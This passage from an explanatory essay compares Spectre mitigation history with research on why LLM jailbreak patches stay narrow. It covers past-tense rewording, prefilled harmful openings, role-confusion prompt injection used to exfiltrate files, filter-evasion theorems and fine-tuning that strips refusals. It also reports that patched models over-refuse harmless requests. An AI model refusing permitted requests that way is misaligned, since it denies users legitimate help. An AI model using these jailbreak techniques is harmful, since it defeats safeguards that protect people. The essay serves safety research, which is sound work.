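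Each defense in the first table lasted between about one and four years before somebody published a way around it. Retpoline lasted longest, from 2018 to 2022, while Safe RET lasted three years and jmp2ret about one. Those intervals depend on how many people were looking for bypasses, and most of the attacks came from a few university groups, particularly at ETH Zurich and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Finding a new bypass takes specialists months of reverse engineering, so the patches have probably put the attacks beyond most people's reach, but they have not stopped specialists from finding more.

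*This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) predicted that this approach would burden many generations of hardware with layers of mitigations and leave them vulnerable to both known and future variants. New variants have kept appearing in the three years since, as it predicted. The prediction fits known variants less well, because the original attacks no longer work in their original form on an up-to-date system. When they return, as Inception did in TONTOU, somebody has found a new way to set them up.

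### Use by real attackers

There is no public evidence that criminals or spies have used speculative-execution flaws. In May 2025, Intel said it was not aware of any real-world exploits of transient execution vulnerabilities, the category that includes Spectre and Meltdown. Intel and AMD had told Dark Reading the same about Retbleed in 2022 (*Researchers Devise New Speculative Execution Attacks Against Some Intel, AMD CPUs*). Cloudflare found no signs of active exploitation on its service. According to The Hacker News, none of the three Turin flaws was in the US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities as of November 12, 2026.

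Most of these statements come from companies with a reason to be reassuring, and an attack that only reads memory may leave little for an investigator to find. The absence of reports therefore does not prove that nobody has tried, but it is consistent with how much work the attacks take. Wikner believed that earlier demonstrations had used toy victims and that the 2024 exploit, nearly seven years after the disclosure, was the first to use Spectre to leak data between real programs. An attacker who can already run code on a machine will often have an easier way to get its secrets.

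Software developers seem to have drawn the same conclusion. A program can have Linux run the prediction barrier for it when the processor switches between processes. Among the programs Wikner looked at, including ones that handle passwords with full administrator rights, only Google Chrome used this option.

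## What mathematical arguments say about complete fixes

A patch history can show that nobody has fixed a flaw so far. Proving that a flaw can't be fixed takes an argument that covers every patch of some kind, while proving that it has been fixed takes one that covers every attack of some kind. Researchers have made both kinds of argument about processors. The best-known results about language models are negative, meaning that they rule out certain kinds of fix.

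### Why Chrome moved sites into separate processes

Google Chrome has been unusually cautious about Spectre since 2018. A browser runs code written by strangers, since almost every web page contains JavaScript. In 2018, Chrome could run code from several sites in one process, so all their data lay in memory that the same program could read. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, kept the sites apart in software. Before a read, it checked that the position was inside the list being read or that the object had the expected type.

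In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues at Google concluded that checks like these can't protect a secret from hostile code in the same address space. They had spent about a year attacking and defending V8.

Their argument generalizes the cache timing that Spectre uses. A program gets the same results from many different internal states of a processor. Any optimization works by making some of those states faster than others, so a program with a clock can tell them apart.

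A coarser clock does not stop a program from detecting small timing differences. On a 3 GHz processor, finding a value in the fastest cache takes about 3 nanoseconds less than finding it in the next one, while the clocks that most programming languages offer tick about every 1,000 nanoseconds. But a program can repeat the operation a few hundred times, until the differences add up to more than one tick. An optimization that stopped working after a while would prevent this, but it would save only a fixed amount of time however long the program ran, so it would hardly be worth building. A clock could hide the time saved only by making the program wait, which would cancel the saving.

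V8's checks are branches, so a processor that mispredicts one can speculatively run code that the check should have blocked, and that code can access secrets. Mcilroy and colleagues found vulnerabilities in many ordinary features of programming languages. They used several of them to build what they call a universal read gadget, a routine that obeys all the rules of its language but can still read any address in its process.

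They also tried to close the leak. Their best defense against variant 1 resembled speculative load hardening, and blanked every address the program read from whenever the processor was on a wrong path. They proved it correct for a simplified model of a processor. It did not help with variant 4, in which the processor wrongly guesses that a read does not depend on an earlier write. The speculative read may then miss a safe value that the program has just written. "Variant 4 defeats everything we could think of", they wrote. Protecting just one kind of temporary storage would have meant redesigning the back end of V8's compiler, and the browser's millions of lines of C++ would have needed protection too. The defenses were also easy to remove by accident, because they do nothing in ordinary execution. An optimization that one engineer added to V8 removed some of them.

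Chrome shipped some of these defenses in versions 64 to 67, then switched to site isolation, which runs code from different sites in different processes. A process can normally read only the memory that the operating system has mapped for it, so a hostile page that gets past every check in V8 may still find only its own site's data. KAISER similarly protects the kernel from Meltdown by moving the kernel's data out of reach. In terms of the four outcomes, Chrome accepted the leak inside each process and limited the damage. It now depends on the hardware to keep processes apart, and attacks on variant 2 put that separation in doubt.

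The timing argument applies to any processor that optimizes and any program that can measure time. The conclusion about software is less certain, because Mcilroy and colleagues did not prove that a comprehensive software defense is impossible. They knew of none, and did not believe variant 4 had an effective software defense. They were also writing about 2019 chips, and left hardware defenses as an open problem.

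### Proofs that depend on a description of the chip

Kocher and colleagues called for a new agreement between hardware and software makers about what a processor may reveal. Researchers now write such agreements as hardware-software contracts. A processor's manual specifies the result of each instruction, but usually not what an observer could learn from its timing. A contract adds a list of what running a program may reveal, such as the addresses it reads and the direction it takes at each branch.

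Under this contract, the chip maker has to ensure that the processor reveals nothing beyond the list, and the programmer has to ensure that nothing on the list depends on a secret. If both succeed, the secret is safe from anyone who can observe only what the contract covers, even if they use an attack that nobody has invented yet. A patch for a known attack can't guarantee protection against future ones.

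Cryptographic programmers have done the programmer's half, called constant-time programming, for more than twenty years. Spectre undermined it because the usual rules depended on the processor running only the instructions the program calls for. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores a secret, overwrites it with harmless data in a loop, and then uses whatever is stored there as an address. The program reveals only the harmless data when its instructions run in order, but it reveals the secret if the processor wrongly guesses that the loop is already over.

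To rule this out, a programmer has to show that the program leaks no secrets even when the attacker controls every guess. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues found a way to do this with older tools that don't account for speculation. They rewrite the program to take the guesses as an additional input and follow them as part of its ordinary execution. They proved that the original program is secure under speculation if and only if the rewritten one is secure without it. The method mostly covers variant 1, with an extension for variant 4.

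*Triosecuris* (Baumann, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a defense correct for any program, cryptographic or not. The defense covers variant 1, variant 2 and attacks on return predictions. It builds on CET, an Intel chip feature that stops the processor from jumping to places the compiler has not marked as valid destinations. Earlier defenses using CET still let the processor jump to the wrong function if that function was in an approved set. In Triosecuris, the program records which function it is about to call, and each function compares that record with its own address when it starts. If they differ, the processor guessed wrong, and the program blanks any value that could leak.

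The security property is relative security, which Dongol applied to AI agents. It holds when speculation leaks nothing that the program wouldn't leak without it. A program called a proof assistant checked every step of the roughly 6,800-line argument.

However, the proof applies to an idealized chip and a simple programming language. Baumann and colleagues assume that CET works as modeled even during speculation, which Intel has confirmed for some of its current processors. They also assume that the operating system clears the return stack when it switches between programs, and that a predicted return can land only immediately after a function call. They have not yet built the defense into a real compiler. The proof also does not cover variant 4, which Chrome's developers could not fix.

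A proof that a defense is secure can fail in practice if the chip differs from its description, as some Intel chips did when a microcode bug weakened their prediction barrier. A simple model can also leave out events such as a badly timed interrupt, as in TONTOU. *ProSpeCT* (2023) presents a hardware design for speculation that is provably secure for constant-time programs. If an attack succeeds against a verified defense, at least one of the proof's stated assumptions must be false, so engineers can start by checking those assumptions.

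### Behaviors that training makes rare

One of the earliest negative results for language models, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), concerns safety training that makes a bad behavior very unlikely without eliminating it.

They treat a model as a probability distribution over text, and split it into two parts:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

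P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves better, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. The authors define bad behavior by assuming that every sentence has a true score between −1 and +1 for the behavior in question. They then assume that P₋'s average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. They also assume that P₋'s text is distinguishable from P₊'s, meaning that each further sentence drawn from P₋ provides, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, β, that it came from P₋ rather than P₊.

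Under these assumptions, for any α above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ or below it. The prompt needs no more than about

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences.

This works like updating on evidence. A model continues a text the way similar texts continue, so a prompt that resembles the output of P₋, the bad component, shifts weight toward P₋. The odds against P₋ start at roughly 1/α. Each sentence of such a prompt lowers the logarithm of those odds by about β, so P₋ dominates after about log(1/α)/β sentences.

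The result is discouraging for developers because the prompt an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad behavior becomes rarer. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30, which implies an initial weight for the bad component of between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With their estimates of β, which ran from 5 to 20, the main term in the formula comes to between one and six sentences. If further training made the behavior a thousand times rarer, an attacker would need at most about a sentence and a half more.

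Other common defenses also force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't block the attack. If the developer places protective text before the user's message, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the user must add enough text to outweigh them. If the developer generates *n* answers and keeps the best one, the formula for the required length gains only a log *n* term.

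The experiments fit the theory reasonably well. They tested traits such as agreeableness in Llama 2 13B Chat, using a separately trained model in place of P₋ because nobody can extract the real component. The theory predicted that the model's behavior would change after about three sentences, and it did change at about that length. β was five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the same model before that training. The paper conjectures that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out.

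The proof also gives a way to construct the prompt and a bound on its length. But the theorem requires P₋ to keep behaving badly after every prompt, so α isn't guaranteed to be above zero just because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text. If training taught a model to return to good behavior however the conversation had gone, it might have no such component left. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that has lost the bad behavior altogether. Agreeableness is a matter of tone, which a few sentences can easily set, but it is less clear that a few sentences can elicit expert help with a weapon.

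The theorem also assumes that the model's weights stay fixed and that nothing else controls the model while it runs. Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that intervene in the model's internal activity during use.

### Judging a text by itself

If a developer can't rely on the model to refuse, they can filter its inputs and outputs. In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argued that a filter can't always determine from a text whether its meaning is harmful.

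Their first argument is about programs, which language models read and write. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behavior, such as ever producing a particular output, and others don't, then no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behavior. A perfect filter for malicious code would be such a procedure, so it can't exist.

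Rice's theorem is about idealized computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real ones. They point to the continuing difficulty of malware detection as a sign that the idealization is not misleading. Still, the theorem rules out only a filter that never errs in either direction. A cautious filter can refuse every program it cannot verify, but it will also refuse some harmless ones.

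Their second theorem applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that a harmful text stays harmful when encoded, if the recipient can decode it. It also assumes that the model can encode its answers in any reversible way the user specifies, and that the filter does not know which encodings the user can reverse. Under these assumptions, a consistent filter must allow every text or none.

Suppose a filter allows a soup recipe and forbids a poison recipe. Some reversible rule turns the poison recipe into the soup recipe. The filter cannot rule out that the model has applied this rule and that the user knows how to reverse it, so it has to treat the soup recipe as a possible poison recipe. The same is true of any other text it might allow.

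This is an odd worst case. A rule that turns a particular poison recipe into a particular soup recipe more or less has to contain the poison recipe, and a user who already has that recipe doesn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues partly recognize this problem, noting that attackers don't usually know in advance which outputs a filter permits and so would have to rely on a general-purpose encoding. But text in such an encoding rarely looks like a soup recipe, and a filter could refuse anything it can't read.

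The theorem also covers only filters that judge the output. A filter that reads the user's request as well might find the encoding rule there. For input filters, the paper relies instead on the argument about programs, that in the worst case the only way to learn what a set of instructions will do is to run the model on them. The paper also leaves open whether 2024 models could follow arbitrary encoding rules, although a model that can run code can do so.

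A person can also ask for several harmless things separately and combine the answers into something harmful. This limitation seems more relevant to everyday use, and no filter that checks one answer at a time can prevent it, however accurate it is. Glukhov and colleagues recommend filtering by form instead of meaning, for example by checking for specified patterns, and borrowing access controls from computer security. Such rules allow guarantees, but only about the patterns and permissions someone has written down.

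### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers usually make filters much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (ICLR, 2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved that this difference in computing power can matter in principle.

The proof involves an attacker who writes prompts quickly, a filter that has limited time to examine each one, and a model that can spend much longer. Its main assumption, which comes from cryptography, is that some puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have several candidates, the first from 1996, and widely believe they are secure but have not proved it.

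If such puzzles exist, a prompt can have a harmful meaning that the model has time to work out but the filter does not. No test that the filter has time to run can tell this prompt from an innocent one, so the filter must either let harmful prompts through or block innocent ones too. The attacker and the model don't need to share a secret, so any user could write such a prompt. Ball and colleagues also prove that the result extends to some filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them.

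The proof shows that *some* model has this weakness, using one its authors built for the purpose, but not that GPT or Claude has it. They justify this with the case of an outside body, such as a regulator, that must filter a model whose insides it cannot examine. That body needs a filter that works for any model it might be given, so one model with the weakness is enough to show that no filter of this kind is safe in general. For a developer guarding its own model, the theorem is much weaker evidence.

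The result for output filters is in one way stronger, since it holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. But it assumes harm so hard to recognize that establishing it may take far longer than either the model or the filter can run. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. The paper also states that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Many answers people seek through jailbreaks, such as working instructions for a weapon, are probably closer to this easy case, at least for a filter with knowledge of the subject.

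Ball and colleagues also tested two real filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters, let 34% of them through, and the smaller ShieldGemma let through 79%. Disguising the prompts raised Llama Guard 2's figure to between 66% and 88%, depending on the disguise. The researchers take these results as support for their theory. But the failures on undisguised prompts have little to do with cryptography. Those prompts were in plain language, and these fairly small filters missed them, so better training might help. The results with disguised prompts are closer to what the theorem describes.

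The authors conclude that developers must devote as much computation to safety as to capability, and that filters need access to the model's internals. Their proof shows only that a filter much weaker than the model is not enough in the worst case. It does not show that an equally strong filter would be enough. It also does not rule out probes that read the main model's internal activity, because the main model has already done the computationally demanding work by then.

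### Whether models know who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) make a different kind of argument in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, based on measurements inside real models. They presented it at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. A chat model receives a single stream of text, in which the developer's software tags each part with its role: system instructions, the user's messages, the output of tools such as a web search, the model's own reasoning, or its replies to the user. Each role carries a different authority. For example, the model should follow the user's requests but treat a web page only as information.

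The researchers tested whether models use the tags to identify roles. They put identical passages of ordinary web text inside each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a real conversation in a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model. The probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That average was 83% when the researchers removed all the tags and 85% when they labeled the whole conversation as coming from the user.

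Style almost completely overrode the labels. This also happened when text written in a user's style was labeled as tool output. In four models, the probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that a user had written it. Text that sounds like a trusted source can therefore gain that source's authority, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

The confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe found the least confusion and 70% when it found the most. In a test with jailbreaks, the success rates were 9% and 90%. When the researchers reworded the jailbreaks to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which makes it likely that the style causes the failures.

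Ye and colleagues infer from this that models which resist known attacks have mostly memorized them. *The Illusion of Role Separation*, a 2025 paper, had already examined whether training teaches models to tell roles apart or only to recognize familiar triggers. If models only recognize triggers, each patch blocks one attack but leaves others of the same kind possible. A model that learns to distrust everything resembling a known attack will also distrust some legitimate requests.

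In July 2026, MIT Technology Review reported the stronger claim, quoted in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, that no amount of training will fully solve the problem, because roles are so basic to these models. In the same report, Ye said more cautiously that there was "a real probability" that the problem is fundamentally unsolvable. The ICML paper is more cautious still, listing as an open question how model design and training could produce a clean separation of roles.

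The paper's evidence can't settle that question. The probes covered four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, all built and trained in roughly the current way, and a different kind of training might produce something else. Some researchers are already trying to build the source of each piece of text into the model's internal representation, so that no wording could imitate it. No theorem rules out that this could withstand adaptive attacks, but it still has to be tested.

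Models also differ in how vulnerable they are to this. The researchers' own jailbreak succeeded more than 80% of the time against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and the older o4-mini, but only 17% to 52% against three versions of GPT-5. Those rates are still high for models that had resisted standard jailbreaks almost completely, but developers can evidently make attacks harder even when models have a basic flaw in how they read text.

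Role confusion explains only part of the jailbreak problem. Ye and colleagues note that jailbreaking is broader than the impersonation they studied. A model that always identified the speaker correctly would still need a way to handle users who openly ask for something forbidden.

### Secrets have a definition and harm does not

All of these results depend on a definition of what must not happen. Researchers can supply one for processors, but they have had to assume that one exists for harmful answers.

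| Result | What somebody has to define | Where the definition comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Arranz-Olmos and colleagues | Which inputs are secret, and what an attacker can observe | The programmer marks the secrets; a model of the chip lists the leaks |
| Baumann and colleagues | What the program may leak | The program's own leaks when it runs in order |
| Dongol | What an agent may leak | An imaginary twin that ignores injected instructions |
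| Wolf and colleagues | How good or bad each sentence is | An assumed true score |
| Glukhov and colleagues | Which texts are permissible | An assumed set of permitted texts |
| Ball and colleagues, on output filters | How harmful each output is | An assumed measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult |

The first two definitions require no judgment about content. To check that a program keeps a secret, one can compare two runs that differ only in the secret. If an observer can't tell the runs apart, the secret hasn't leaked, whatever it contains. Dongol's proof works because it compares an agent with its twin in the same way.

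No such comparison is available for harmful answers. The same paragraph of chemistry may be suitable for a student and unsuitable for somebody planning a poisoning, and the model often can't distinguish between them. A developer can write a detailed policy, but it will be in ordinary language, and people will disagree about borderline cases. Training examples and test questions cover only some of the cases the policy applies to, so a model can handle all of them correctly without anyone having established how it behaves on the rest.

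A precise definition would make clear what a proof had to establish, but somebody would still have to prove that a network with billions of learned weights satisfies it. Developers can already define narrower rules precisely, such as Dongol's limits on an agent's tools. The surrounding software enforces such rules whatever the model does, which makes them the closest equivalent in AI systems to Meltdown's permission check. A rule against giving harmful help depends on the judgment of the model or a filter, and none of these proofs guarantees that the judgment will be right.

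## Experiments that patch a model and test what the patch covers

Researchers can measure what a particular patch covers, which none of the proofs about language models determines. They take a jailbreak that works, patch the model or the filter in front of it, and then test the original jailbreak, close variants of it, and abilities that the patch should not have affected. If the patch also stops variants that the researchers did not use to make it, it has done more than block one instance.

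### How far a patch reaches

Refusals can depend on small features of a request, such as its tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests and had a language model reword each one in the past tense, up to 20 times. They counted the attack as successful if any version got a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Meta's Llama-3 8B, the most resistant of the eight models in the main test. The future tense worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude.

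The researchers also tried prompts from an older attack, which other people had optimized against a different model. As judged by Llama-3 70B, those prompts succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 1% against the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense requests, scored by the same judge, succeeded more often against the newer model, at 65% compared with 47%. R2D2, a research model with extra training against the older attack, was the most vulnerable of all to the past tense, with a 98% success rate as judged by GPT-4.

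Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix this weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it, that is, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. They paired 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the original requests with refusals, mixed these with ordinary conversations, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. When refusals made up 5% of the mix, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%. The patch therefore covered past-tense requests that weren't in the fine-tuning examples. The researchers tested the repaired model on present-tense and past-tense requests, so the result leaves open whether it had learned anything about disguised requests in general.

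In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried to make patches cover more than the examples they were built from. They noted that people had publicly broken even leading defenses within hours of release, and suggested that developers might do better to watch for new jailbreaks and respond quickly. In their experiment, the defender sees as few as one successful example of each of six published jailbreak strategies. A language model then writes up to 1,000 imitations per strategy that copy the example's style but make different requests. The defender updates the defense using these imitations and harmless queries.

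The researchers compared five ways of doing this on GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with a classifier that screened the prompts. Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind, and more than 15 on variants that the classifier had not been trained on. Much of this improvement depended on the imitations. Without them, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both test sets, compared with 1.3% when the classifier was trained on 1,000 imitations per strategy.

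Another of the five methods had a language model write text-matching rules to catch the jailbreaks. From one example, it also achieved a more than 15-fold reduction on the strategies used to write the rules, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants. Two patches can therefore perform similarly on the reported attack but differ considerably in which other attacks they cover.

This experiment, the most encouraging of the early ones, suggests that a developer can block a fair share of a jailbreak's variants without having seen them all. But the researchers had chosen the variants in advance, so nobody was searching the retrained classifier for weak spots. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design around it. They also assume that a developer can recognize a successful jailbreak after it happens, but by then a single answer may already have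 done serious harm.

### What a patch breaks

A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, so the first two measurements mean little without the third, over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it with 100 harmless but borderline requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. They kept the number of refusals in the training data constant and varied the amount of ordinary conversation.

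| Share of refusals in the training data | Attack success rate, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The patch that removed the past-tense attack also made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse about one in five of these harmless requests, up from 3%. The new rate is not unreasonable, since Llama-3 8B refuses 19% without any such patch. The researchers think more data would improve the trade-off. Peng and colleagues largely avoided the problem by setting their retrained classifier's threshold to keep refusals near their original level. However, they measured this on ordinary user queries, which are easier to tell apart from attacks than borderline ones are.

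In October 2026, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues published *PatchBench*, the most direct test of all three measurements. They began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, removed the unsuitable ones, and ran the rest on eight open-weight models. From the resulting 122,512 answers, they selected 400 clear failures, 50 per model, in which the model had given usable harmful help. Selecting failures matters because a patch has nothing to repair if the model already refuses the prompt.

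For each failure, the researchers generated 19 harmful variants: paraphrases, translations, and versions with changed punctuation, capitals or spelling. They also generated ten harmless neighbors. Five kept the structure of the original request but asked for something innocent, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent question. They checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

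The patches in this study use activation steering, which makes refusal more likely by altering the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing the weights. The researchers tried four versions on four models. The table gives the scores before and after patching for five of the 16 combinations.

| Model | Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbors answered | Change in MMLU score |
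|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | AlphaSteer | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | AdaSteer | 32.2% → 77.2% | 99.2% → 96.0% | −11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAST | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | AdaSteer | 18.2% → 87.6% | 98.8% → 86.7% | −4.0 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | AST | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.2 points |

The unpatched models already refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful requests, although each request was either a jailbreak that had worked or a close copy of one. Evidently, many slight rewordings of a working jailbreak failed even without a patch. The patches raised the refusal rate considerably, but the highest rate was 95.6%, from AST on Qwen. AST pushes every answer toward refusal, and it also made Qwen refuse a third of the harmless neighbors.

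The Llama result is the most useful warning for developers because CAST barely changed the model's general score, yet the model stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless neighbors. A developer who checked only the reported jailbreaks and a standard ability test would have thought the patch had almost no side effects. On Llama, AlphaSteer mostly blocked harmless requests that shared the structure of a harmful one, while on Gemma, CAST blocked more of those that shared words with a harmful one. Both patches were responding partly to something other than harm.

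Canesse and colleagues used light edits rather than attacks designed against the patch, and the four models are small. Steering toward refusal may also be less precise than retraining. Still, the same trade-off appears in the tense experiment, where the researchers retrained the model.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

One explanation for narrow patches is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training and found most of the difference in those tokens. They call this shallow alignment.

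The safety-trained Llama-2 7B Chat began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers forced its replies to begin with an apology and "I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. Even without safety training, the model had learned from ordinary writing how to continue a refusal once it was given the opening.

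Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model produced harmful text in 42% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%.

A little arithmetic shows how training can reach this state. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a particular harmful answer is a product:

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

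Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. If the second factor stays large, the model will still continue a harmful answer once something has started it. Standard training does little to shrink the second factor. People who write example refusals put them at the beginning, since nobody naturally gives half of a dangerous answer and then declines. When developers instead score answers the model has written itself, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what would have followed.

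Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical account of the same effect. Training adjusts a model's weights more where its predictions are worse. Once a refusal is under way, the untrained model already predicts the rest of it well, so the later tokens teach it little. They prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of its predictions to changes in the weights is less than

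C × √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores. As the model becomes more certain, ε shrinks and so does the training signal.

The proof assumes near-certainty about the next token, which real models do not reach. On Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5. They treat this as a weaker version of their assumption, which is reasonable because there are many ways to say the same thing. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens later in the reply.

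If safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin its response, a patch for one jailbreak may do the same. The model would learn to start with a refusal when it sees the reported input, but would do little to resist an attack that makes it start differently. This can't fully explain why patches are narrow, however. GPT-4o answered harmful requests phrased in the past tense without anyone supplying its first words, presumably because its training had not taught it to recognize them as requests it should refuse. A model can therefore fail because it doesn't recognize a harmful request, or because it doesn't stop once it has begun a harmful answer.

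The evidence for shallow alignment also has limits. Most of Qi and colleagues' experiments used Llama 2 and the first Gemma models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models and settings, but is too weak to show that safety as a whole is just a filter added on top. Newer models can share the weakness, however. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

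### Training that reaches further into the reply

Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by training Llama-2 7B Chat to recover after starting a harmful answer. They made 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, then switched to the refusal. Ordinary training data does not contain such replies because they make no sense as conversation. The researchers also included harmless requests to preserve the model's other behavior.

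When attackers supplied five to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the training reduced their success rate from between 42% and 57% to between 3% and 5%. The training also helped against attacks it had not included. The success rate of an attack that searches for an effective string of characters fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The patch was aimed at a suspected cause and weakened several attacks at once, as one would hope if the explanation is right, but it did not eliminate any of them.

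Other researchers have since extended the effect further into the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, including well past the opening. Lyu and colleagues trained models to recover from short pieces of harmful text placed anywhere in a refusal, and found that they became more robust to that kind of disruption.

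Zhang and colleagues used much longer stretches of harmful text to test whether a model that learns to recover at one depth can recover at any depth. After 500 tokens, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B with deeper training still refused to continue between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never did. Claude Sonnet 4, which withstood short stretches, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers conclude that deeper training moves the point of failure further into the reply. This resembles AMD's successive patches for return prediction, each of which reduced the vulnerability without eliminating it.

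The proposed defense uses signals already present in the model's internal activity. During a harmful answer, it briefly inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and a simple probe reads the activity there. The probe could tell harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy. If the software stops the reply whenever the probe detects harm, the effective refusal rate stays near 100% even after 2,500 tokens. The method also cut the success rate of several well-known prompt attacks from above 50% to below 3%, with few extra refusals of harmless requests.

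These results suggest that a model can internally represent its reply as harmful and still keep writing it. But the probe is a classifier safeguard, so anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model can leave it out. A prompt optimized to fool both the probe and the model would also be a harder test than existing attacks.

### How later fine-tuning undoes a patch

Customers often fine-tune language models for their own purposes, which owners of processors can't usually do with their chips. Fine-tuning can quickly remove refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful replies on a separate test rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, to 76.4% after four and to 87.9% after six. The updates changed the model's predictions most at the start of the reply, where the earlier safety training had also had most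 of its effect.

Fine-tuning can weaken a patch even when nobody intends it to. Training the same model to summarize conversations, with no harmful examples, raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, while training on school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma 7B's rate hardly changed after training on any of the three tasks. A customer who fine-tunes a patched model may therefore lose some of the patch without noticing, but how much depends on the model and the task.

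Qi and colleagues found a partial remedy by changing the fine-tuning procedure to penalize large shifts in the first five tokens of a reply. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama then gave harmful replies in 4.6% of tests instead of 88.9%. The model still learned the summarization task almost as well as before, though it lost about four points of accuracy in mathematics. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this penalty, but not on people who have downloaded the weights and want to remove the refusals.

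For that situation, developers would need a model that resists harmful fine-tuning. Deeper training helped somewhat in Qi and colleagues' tests, but the fine-tuning still worked. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) addresses this more directly by exposing the model to simulated fine-tuning attacks during training. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, this reduced attack success by 53% to 68% compared with the next-best method. The protection weakened as the attacker used more examples, so it made attacks harder but did not rule them out.

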